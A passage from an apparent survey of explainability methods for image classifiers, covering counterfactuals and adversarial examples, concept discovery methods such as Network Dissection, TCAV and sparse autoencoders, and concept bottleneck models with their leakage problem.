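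Redundancy also affects deletion curves. Chockler and colleagues describe a starfish image with four separate sufficient parts, where the ReX map has an excellent insertion area (0.97) but a mediocre deletion area (0.32). They argue that the score falls slowly because deletion must destroy all four parts before the classifier drops the label, so a high deletion area can reflect the image and the classifier instead of a bad map. This argument favours ReX, which does worse than integrated gradients on deletion, but it is correct. The bus classifier keeps its label after losing its top-ranked patch, even if the ranking is good.

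### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Masking can only take evidence away, whereas a counterfactual can change an image in any direction. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions. Their model case is a loan: the bank's program refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted one with £45,000. For a classifier f and an image x, the task is to

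minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x) and d measures distance.

Browne and Swift (2020) observe in *Semantics and explanation* that since 2014 researchers had been solving the problem of finding the smallest change that gives an image a different label, in their work on adversarial examples. These are images with changes too slight for people to notice that make a network confidently give a wrong answer. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. If it has 150,528 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, then shifting each input by 0.004, about one brightness level in 256, can move the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 6. The smallest change that produces another label is then a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which explains nothing to the person looking at it.

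The same computation therefore gives a helpful sentence about income but a baffling picture. Wachter and her co-authors gave two reasons for the difference. The first was that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers changed only a single, visible pixel, and that for most images this was still enough to produce some wrong label. The second reason was that adversarial images are not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift answer that such images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, and that people already live among manipulated images.

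Browne and Swift conclude that the two cases differ only in the meaning of the changed features, since income means something to the applicant but the redness of one pixel does not. A counterfactual could refer to hidden units if their meanings were known. In an example Browne and Swift invent, an image was labelled "building" because neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". They concede that few units have such clear meanings.

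*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the two are different kinds of object. A perfect digit classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 altered just enough to become a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples because nobody could fool it. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only needs to be close enough. Changing meaningful features can still deceive a classifier. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do.

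Freiesleben is right that the definition of an adversarial example needs a true label from outside the classifier, but misclassification does not separate changes that explain from changes that baffle. The picture of a car that was classified as a "horse" after a source tag was added is close to the original and misclassified, yet it is an excellent explanation because anyone can see what the added pixels are. The false loan application likewise shows that the bank's program counts pets. Browne and Swift have the better argument here, and Freiesleben himself agrees that the difference is semantic.

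### Restricting changes to realistic images

Browne and Swift thought that explaining image networks would require either using meaningful inputs or finding meanings in the hidden layers. Newer methods instead add the condition that x′ must lie on the data manifold, the small subset of all possible pixel grids that look like real images, and use a generative model to stay on it. Following the gradient through pixel space tends to produce adversarial examples. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) therefore run essentially the same attack on a compressed representation of the image to obtain counterfactuals.

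*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method of this family, which worked on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. One network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, a second turns lists back into images, and a third rejects lists that do not resemble those of real images. The program makes variants of the list, has the classifier label the resulting images, and fits a decision tree to the results. It then finds the nearest rule in the tree that leads to another label and displays images that satisfy that rule.

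Most recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *FiRe* (2026) describes two influential designs, DiME and ACE. DiME uses the classifier's gradients to guide the noise removal, which is slow. ACE starts with an adversarial search, then uses the diffusion model to make the change more meaningful. Later methods are faster. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edits to regions that matter for the decision and reports running more than 30 times faster than its baseline. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) replaces diffusion with a process that needs less computation and moves the image directly towards a chosen class.

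Realistic changes are easier to understand, but they may still be adversarial examples, as *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) shows. A classifier's score varies in accidental ways even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change that flips the label may exploit this variation. DiME, ACE and several related methods have no safeguard against this. The paper adds that image quality is the wrong goal, since a crude picture that exposes a reliance on the background is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

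One method trains a copy of the classifier with a smoother score, follows the copy's gradients, and stops only when the original classifier changes its answer. It also blocks changes used in earlier counterfactuals to search for different ones. For a photograph of a blond person, one counterfactual darkens the hair and another adds a beard. The beard is more revealing because it suggests that the classifier's answer about hair colour depends on something else.

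These methods weaken Browne and Swift's claim about where meaning must come from. In the beard example, a generative model trained on photographs supplied a change that people can recognise, and nobody had to interpret a hidden unit. However, Bender and colleagues explain that passing the gradient through the diffusion model suppresses the part that leads away from realistic images. If a classifier relies on a faint texture that no person would notice, the explanation may omit that texture and instead show a visible change that also flips the label.

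*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closest to what Browne and Swift asked for. It builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of named concepts. When a user switches a concept on or off, the model redraws only the relevant regions of the image, so the counterfactual includes the name of the changed concept as well as a picture. However, the method requires a classifier designed for this purpose and cannot be applied to an ordinary, already trained network.

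## Concepts found in the activations of a trained network

An ordinary classifier has no layer of named concepts, but its activations may carry information about concepts that people can name. A heatmap does not identify these concepts. If a saliency map for "zebra" is brightest on the animal's flank, the classifier may have responded to the stripes, the mixture of black and white, or the curve of the belly, and the map could look the same in all three cases. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) raises the same problem for aircraft. A heatmap that highlights a wing does not show whether the network has a feature for the wing's shape or is responding to its markings or the background.

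Concept-based methods look inside a trained network for concepts, which in this literature are features of its activations associated with properties people can name. A layer with 512 units turns an image, or one position in it, into 512 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) explains that a concept may be a single unit, a direction in this space (a weighted combination of units) or a cluster of nearby points. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also counts typical training examples and phrases from class descriptions as concepts, though these so far appear only in classifiers designed around them.

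The everyday sense of "concept" is more demanding. Someone who has the concept of a head knows that a head is part of a body, and so can infer from seeing one that a person or an animal is there. In knowledge representation, too, a concept is a logical predicate with stated relations to other predicates. A direction in activation space can correlate with heads without having any such implications. Directions for "fluffy" and "ear" do not even indicate whether the ear is fluffy.

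### Decodable, selective and used

Papers often conflate three claims about a concept and a network. A concept is decodable from a layer if one can tell from the layer's activations whether the image contains it. A unit is selective for a concept if it responds only to that concept. The classifier uses a concept if its score for a class depends on that concept.

A layer might have two units, a and b. Unit a adds the amount of stripes in the image to the amount of grass, and unit b measures grass alone. The amount of stripes can be decoded exactly as a − b, but neither unit is selective for stripes. If the network's score for "trout" is 5 − b, the score falls as the amount of grass increases and does not depend on stripes.

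| Claim | Test that supports it | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple classifier detects the concept in new images from the activations | Yes | Yes |
| Selective | A unit is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise | No | Yes, unit b |
| Used | The class score changes when only the concept changes | No | Yes |

### Matching units to labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to name units automatically. They merged several collections of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, added images labelled by texture or scene, and computed a colour name for every pixel. Their program handles each unit as follows:

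1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of the marked pixels and those labelled with the concept.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

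A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. If the concept covers as many pixels as the unit marks, a unit can reach that score with only 7.7% of its marked area on the concept. The examples that Bau and colleagues show on their website score between about 0.09 and 0.29, and even 0.29 corresponds to an overlap of about 45% for areas of equal size. The threshold can also be too strict for large concepts. If sky covers 20% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, all of it sky, the score is only 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 and the unit gets no name. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not change which networks had more named units, which is enough for comparing networks but does not make the name of any one unit reliable.

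Human raters also judged the names. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, they agreed with a human-written description for 194 of 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because the colours and textures in the collection seldom matched what the units responded to.

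To test whether any direction in activation space would match some concept, the team applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of that layer. The rest of the network can undo the rotation, so the class scores stay exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match human concepts far more often than random directions do, but an equally accurate network could lack such units.

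Finding units that match named concepts doesn't show that the classifier uses them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by setting units to zero in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those four lowered the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, although accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed (53.3% to 52.6%). With only those 20 units kept, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

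This is good evidence that the classifier uses these units. Whether it uses snow also depends on how selective the snow unit is, which has to be tested separately. Bau and colleagues tested the selectivity of a unit named "airplane", whose score was only 0.09. They applied a simple threshold to its activation on unseen ImageNet photographs and told airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The scene labels used in training included "runway" and "hangar" but no label for airplanes. The unit is clearly informative about airplanes but, with an error rate of 14%, not perfectly selective.

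### Testing a concept that someone proposes

Network Dissection matches individual units to named concepts, whereas TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) tests whether a concept chosen by the user matters to a class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. To find out whether stripes matter to "zebra", a user collects a few dozen striped images and a set of random ones, runs both through the network and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images.

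The sensitivity of the class score to the concept, for an image x, is

S(x) = g(x) · v,

where g(x) is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. It is the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved a little in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose that, in a layer with two units, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and one zebra photograph has gradient (2, −1). Its sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A second photograph with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with positive sensitivities, so if 80 of 100 zebra photographs have them, the score is 0.8. The score ignores size, so a sensitivity of 0.4 counts as much as one of 40. This matters most near the output, because if everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient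 is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

Even a random set of images yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for the zebra class but failed this test. Training so many linear classifiers takes time, so *FastCAV* (2025) proposes a quicker way to compute the vectors. This method gave similar TCAV results on the network GoogLeNet.

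TCAV tests for decodability directly, since the linear classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether the layer carries the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were decodable in every layer, while objects became easier to decode in later ones. The TCAV score is meant to show whether the network uses the concept, but it can mislead even when the linear classifier is perfect. In the two-unit layer with stripes and grass, the best vector for stripes is (0.71, −0.71), because it has to subtract the grass. The "trout" score, 5 − b, has gradient (0, −1), so the sensitivity to stripes is 0.71 for every image and the TCAV score is 1. But painting stripes on an object raises only a and leaves the trout score unchanged. Moving the activations along the vector both adds stripes and removes grass, and only removing the grass raises the trout score. Retraining the linear classifier with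 fresh random images would not expose the mistake, since the vector would be nearly the same.

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. Testing the networks on uncaptioned pictures showed which cue each had learned. For taxis, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, they relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern. The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps from the same experiment and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. They answered correctly only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and they reported high confidence about equally often whether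 they were right or wrong.

The experiment tested only two saliency methods, on a task suited to concept vectors because picture and caption are easy to separate, but it does show that TCAV can detect which of two competing cues a classifier uses. In a second study, the team examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mildest grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The network often overestimated mild cases by one grade, so the score suggested a possible cause of a known error.

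### Discovering concepts by clustering and factorisation

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone proposes. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called ACE that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It enlarges each piece to the network's input size, records the network's activations and groups pieces with similar activations into clusters. After discarding pieces far from the centre of their cluster, it treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

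The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants were asked to pick the odd one out among six image pieces, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. Participants agreed less on names, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym for a cluster. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A classifier that responds to faces will behave differently from one that responds to people when someone turns away from the camera.

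To test whether the network used these concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. They also pasted pieces from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the original class, so it did not need the parts in the right arrangement to recognize those classes. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs the team inspected. The cluster of jersey pieces shows that this cue recurs across the class, whereas a heatmap could only have marked a jersey in one photograph.

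Clustering assigns each piece to one concept, which is awkward for a piece that shows both a wheel and a police logo. Matrix factorisation lets a piece contain several concepts in different amounts. Suppose three pieces have activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). With the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the first piece is 2 of one concept, the second is 3 of the other, and the third is 2 of one plus 3 of the other. In general, the method finds matrices U and W such that A ≈ UW, where each row of A holds the activations of one piece, each row of W is a concept vector, and U holds the amounts. Clustering is the special case in which each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the common clustering and factorisation methods as one family.

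CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind for image classifiers. It factorises the activations of image crops using only non-negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT factorises it again using an earlier layer. It measures importance by varying the amount of each concept and calculating how much of the variation in the class score each one accounts for. It can also draw heatmaps showing where each concept occurs in an image.

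*ConEx* (2026) develops this combination of concepts and saliency maps. It finds concepts for each class without human labels, represents them as vectors, and maps where each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction. Its masking procedure, adapted to the network's architecture, reduces the noise introduced by cutting images into segments. For a bird, the result might be one map for a yellow beak and another for the feathers, instead of a single bright area over the head. *ConEx* reports better results than earlier methods on benchmarks of faithfulness, segmentation and concept quality, but a concept can still be given the wrong name even if its map locates the beak accurately.

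### Names from a vision-language model

Outlining objects by hand is slow. CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng (2023), replaces the outlines with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP-Dissect uses these networks to score how well each word in a list, which the user can edit, fits each image in an unlabelled probe set. It then compares the scores with a unit's activations on the same images and picks the word that fits the strongly activating images well but fits images in general less well.

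CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, so it can name a unit after the surroundings of the object that the unit responds to. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a feature that responds to licence plates. Nearly every photograph of a licence plate also shows a car, so the method may call the feature "car". They correct this by comparing activations and word scores patch by patch, which distinguishes the plate from the rest of the car.

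A deeper objection is that CLIP is itself an opaque network, so its mistakes carry over into the names. The 2020 version of Network Dissection has the same weakness because it replaced human-drawn outlines with those of a trained segmentation network. The usual reply is that the names are hypotheses that people can check on new images. This is reasonable for a few dozen units, but automatic naming is meant to avoid checking thousands by hand.

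### Sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single name describes them accurately. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a layer with two units represents stripes, spots and feathers by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither unit responds to only one of them, but taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and setting negative results to zero separates the patterns. An image with only stripes gives 1, 0 and 0. An image with stripes and spots gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The results are weaker when patterns occur together, so the scheme works best when few are present at once.

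A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from a network's activations. Its encoder computes a long list of features, z = max(0, Wx + b), from the activations x, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations as x̂ = Dz + c. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|,

where the second term keeps most features at or near zero. Other versions keep only the K largest features instead. Researchers first applied the method widely to language models and later adapted it to vision. Training requires no labels, and nothing in the formula refers to human concepts. Whether the features match any is therefore an empirical question.

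In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how closely sparse autoencoder features match categories in WordNet. This database arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and ImageNet took its classes from it. For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it, found the smallest WordNet category containing them all, and computed the share of that category's classes on the list. A feature that responds to three of a category's four classes scores 0.75. Across all layers of the vision transformer DINOv2, 479 features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 random directions and none of the original units. In one of the later layers, some features matched whole categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. However, the 479 are only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 features, and the comparison may favour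 sparse features, since a unit that is rarely at zero is active for classes of every kind.

Sharma examined whether a classifier uses such features. The classifier was a ConvNeXt that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the classifier's 768 activations per image position into 8,192 features.

Sharma selected eight features that seemed to correspond to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts, and took the 50 image positions where each was most active. Blurring the area around those positions changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random areas of the same photographs. Setting the feature itself to zero everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. The score of the correct class fell by an average of 4.5 in the blurring test, but by only 0.1 when the feature was set to zero. The features therefore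 identified areas that affected the prediction, but blurring an area also removes evidence carried by other features. Removing one feature at a time may also understate its role, as it does for a classifier that needs any two of three patches. The feature names were approximate, since the "landing gear" feature also responded to engines and all 50 of its strongest responses came from Boeing 737s.

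Benou and Riklin Raviv link features to places in the image more systematically. They train one autoencoder on the representation of the whole image and another on its patches, then learn a sparse matrix that approximates each whole-image feature as a sum of patch features. The feature for "street" might then come with maps showing where the crosswalks, cars and pedestrians are. On images with labelled parts, the matrix matched parts to 11 kinds of object with an F1 score (which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found) of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for counting how often features occur together. For classification, they train a new final layer on the autoencoder's features, so the explanations describe that new classifier, not the original.

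### Checking the features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared sparse autoencoder features with properties people had labelled in images. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features each, on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

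For each attribute, their program looks for the feature whose activity best matches the presence of that attribute across images, as measured by F1. It can also combine up to three features and count the attribute as detected if any of them is active. If an attribute occurs in ten images and two features each detect a different five of them, each feature has an F1 of 0.67, but together they reach 1. Combinations scored higher than single features for every kind of autoencoder, which suggests that the autoencoders often split one human concept among several features.

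A matched feature may respond to something that accompanies the attribute, such as the water behind a seabird. The team therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, and in another, an umbrella disappears from a street. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. For the birds, the test score is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. If the feature for "spotted" always switches on and the feature for "plain" always switches off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. For the street scenes, which involve only removals, the highest score is 1.

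The team ran the same tests on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. In both cases, the score for edited pairs fell almost to zero and the matching score was clearly lower, so trained features carry information about the attributes. Two measures from earlier work failed this check. The first rates how similar the images that activate a feature are, and it hardly distinguished trained features from random ones. The second rates how well the features preserve the similarities between images, and it gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

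Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each attribute on the same image representations. These classifiers matched the labels much better than any autoencoder's features did, so many attributes can be decoded from the representations even though no single feature or small group of features isolates them. The features of larger autoencoders often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With one design trained on birds, the matching score rose until the autoencoder had 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. They tested what the features respond to but did not establish whether any classifier uses them.

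Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored autoencoder features without using a fixed list of attributes. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a vision-language model describe each square. A language model read the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature and proposed what the feature stood for. It then used that proposal to predict the activations in ten other images, five of them chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, the autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in activations, but the average score ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that people can understand the features.

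When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions, the score fell from 0.35 to about zero in the configuration they tested, so it does depend on matching each description to its feature. A low score could still come from a vague description instead of an obscure feature. They compared the model's scores with people's on only two features, and the correlation of 0.62 has a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The standard measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with one another or with this score. They conclude that no single measure computed without reference labels is enough to verify that people can interpret the features.

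### Probe images and vocabulary

All these methods depend on the images that people feed into the network, which can make a concept vector represent something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes. The vector had probably picked up the suits in the example photographs. The significance test does not protect against this, because the suits are in the examples every time the training is repeated. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting images to reveal such biases, and they also train vectors to separate two related concepts instead of one concept from random images. Training the "CEO" vector against photographs of other people in suits, for example, would force it to rely on something else. Edited pairs of images isolate the concept more fully, because they change it and leave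 the things that usually appear with it in place.

The vocabulary of concepts is another limit. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from their collection. Their method labelled one unit "crosswalk", whereas a person had described it as responding to horizontal lines. Both descriptions may fit street photographs equally well, but they imply different responses to a picture of window blinds, so running the network on such a picture would help to decide between them. ACE and sparse autoencoders search for concepts without a fixed list, but someone still has to name what they find. Other researchers keep the list and combine its entries with "and", "or" and "not".

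A longer list of names is more likely to include the right one, but it also gives each unit more chances to match a wrong name by accident. Klotz and colleagues had the same problem when they kept the list of attributes fixed and increased the number of features. Even untrained autoencoders matched the labels better as they grew, because there were more features to choose from. The team therefore subtracted the untrained autoencoder's score before comparing sizes.

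## Classifiers built to predict through named concepts

People who name the features of a trained network can get the names wrong. The alternative is to choose the concepts first and train a classifier to calculate its answer from them. Cynthia Rudin argued for interpretable designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), so that explanations are "real, and not posthoc". The tests of saliency maps show how hard it is to find the errors in a post hoc explanation. If the class score is a formula in named concepts, the explanation is part of the calculation. But what the classifier calculates for each concept may not match the concept's name, and much of the later criticism concerns this.

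### Two stages and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. An encoder g turns the image x into concept values, ĉ = g(x), one for each name on a fixed list, such as "has a black bill". A label predictor f then calculates the class scores from those values alone. Researchers had built such systems for particular applications since 2009, and Pang Wei Koh and colleagues developed a general method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. The usual test dataset is CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found CUB in 72 of 123 papers on these models.

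The label predictor is usually one linear layer, so each concept's contribution to a class score is easy to calculate. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, multiplies a concept's weight by the difference between its probability in a given photograph and its average probability in the training photographs. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between that photograph's class score and the average score across the training photographs. For a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the absence of a solid pattern on the belly and breast, followed by the presence of a multicoloured breast.

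Developers can train the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the label predictor learns to predict the class from the true concept values. As *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) explains, the label predictor then receives estimated probabilities only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder comes first and the label predictor learns from its outputs. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

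L_class + λ L_concept,

where L_class penalises wrong classes, L_concept penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets the balance. According to Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, joint training gives the best class accuracy and independent training the best concept accuracy, while sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. Joint training has a side effect, because the gradient of the class loss also reaches the concept units and moves them towards whatever helps to predict the class.

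Soft models give the label predictor a probability or another continuous number for each concept, while hard models give it only 0 or 1.

### Correcting a concept

A user who notices that a concept's value is wrong can correct it and see at once how the class scores change. Suppose the score for "crow" is 2 × black belly + black bill, and the score for "magpie" is 2 × white belly + black bill. In a badly lit photograph, the model gives 0.3 for black belly, 0.7 for white belly and 1 for black bill, so "magpie" wins by 2.4 to 1.6. If the user sets black belly to 1 and white belly to 0, "crow" wins by 3 to 1.

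Correcting concepts works only because the model predicts the class from them. Many networks output concepts alongside the class, and correcting those does not change the class. If the label predictor receives the image as well as the concepts, a correction has some effect, but the user cannot separate it from the image's contribution. Corrections are also harder in models that pass on logits instead of probabilities, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore mark a concept as present by setting its unit to the 95th percentile of that unit's values, and as absent by setting it to the 5th.

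Correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck model leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park's model includes unlabelled "latent classes", each a typical combination of concepts, and a correction shifts probability towards the combinations that fit it. Suppose two combinations are equally likely, and the crown and throat are each black with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The throat is then black with probability 0.5. Once the user confirms a black crown, the probability of the first combination rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

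On CUB, five corrections raised this model's accuracy from 72% to 96.9%, and an ordinary hard model's from 67% to 76.8%. Each correction was applied to the concept whose prediction was least certain. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels rather than from a real birdwatcher, who would make mistakes.

### Comparing parts with stored examples

Prototype networks explain a class by pointing to examples instead of naming concepts. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues trained one using only whole-image class labels. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how the network turns an image into a grid of activations and calculates the squared distance between each patch of the grid and each stored prototype. The network then converts these distances into similarity scores and computes a weighted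 sum of the scores for each class. Every prototype is the encoded version of a patch from a training photograph, so the program can display that patch. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird classified as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of stored clay-coloured sparrows.

The comparison is part of the network's calculation, but a pair of patches does not show how they are alike. The network may have matched the colour of the head, its outline or the background behind it. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore show several training patches for each prototype, which can reveal a shared feature, such as the same shade of blue. The reader still has to identify that feature, as with clusters of image pieces.

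### Leakage

A concept value can carry more information than its name suggests. Leakage is information about the class that a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a score for it, and Moreau and colleagues use this version for concept i:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the predicted concept, c_i is the true concept and y is the class. The entropy H(y) measures the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty.

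Suppose two equally common classes both have wings. The entropy of the class label is then 1 bit. The true concept "has wings" is 1 for every image, so it gives no information about the class, and I(c; y) = 0. If the model always outputs 0.9 for one class and 0.7 for the other, the output identifies the class, and I(ĉ; y) = 1. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A user who reads either output will conclude that the model has detected wings, which is correct but does not explain how the model distinguishes the classes. A label predictor with a cut-off of 0.8 classifies every image correctly. Rounding the outputs, or replacing them with the true concept value, sets them all to 1, which makes the classes indistinguishable and reduces accuracy to 50%.

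The score covers one concept at a time, so it can miss leakage spread over several. For example, two outputs might each be uninformative about the class but agree for one class and differ for the other. A similar score, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage and four other properties that accuracy does not capture, using five designs and three image collections with labelled parts. PartImageNet has only 40 part labels for 158 classes, and a class predictor trained on the true part labels is only about 12% accurate. Hard models reached 9–10%, but soft ones reached 71–75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from information in their concept values that the part names do not convey.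 Checking concept accuracy would not have revealed this leakage, because the soft models predicted at least 98% of the part labels correctly.

Hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, and each of their units corresponded more closely to a single concept. How much accuracy they lose depends on the concept list. On CUB, which has 112 concepts for 200 species, hard models matched the ordinary network (72–73% against 73%).

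### The dispute over leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing requires it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

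They tested this on MPI3D, a collection of pictures of simple objects, with the object's shape as the class. The concept list left out shape and position but included the other known properties. A jointly trained bottleneck model recognised the shape in 99.9% of pictures, while hard versions reached 24%. The jointly trained model's units even carried some information about the object's vertical position, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the class.

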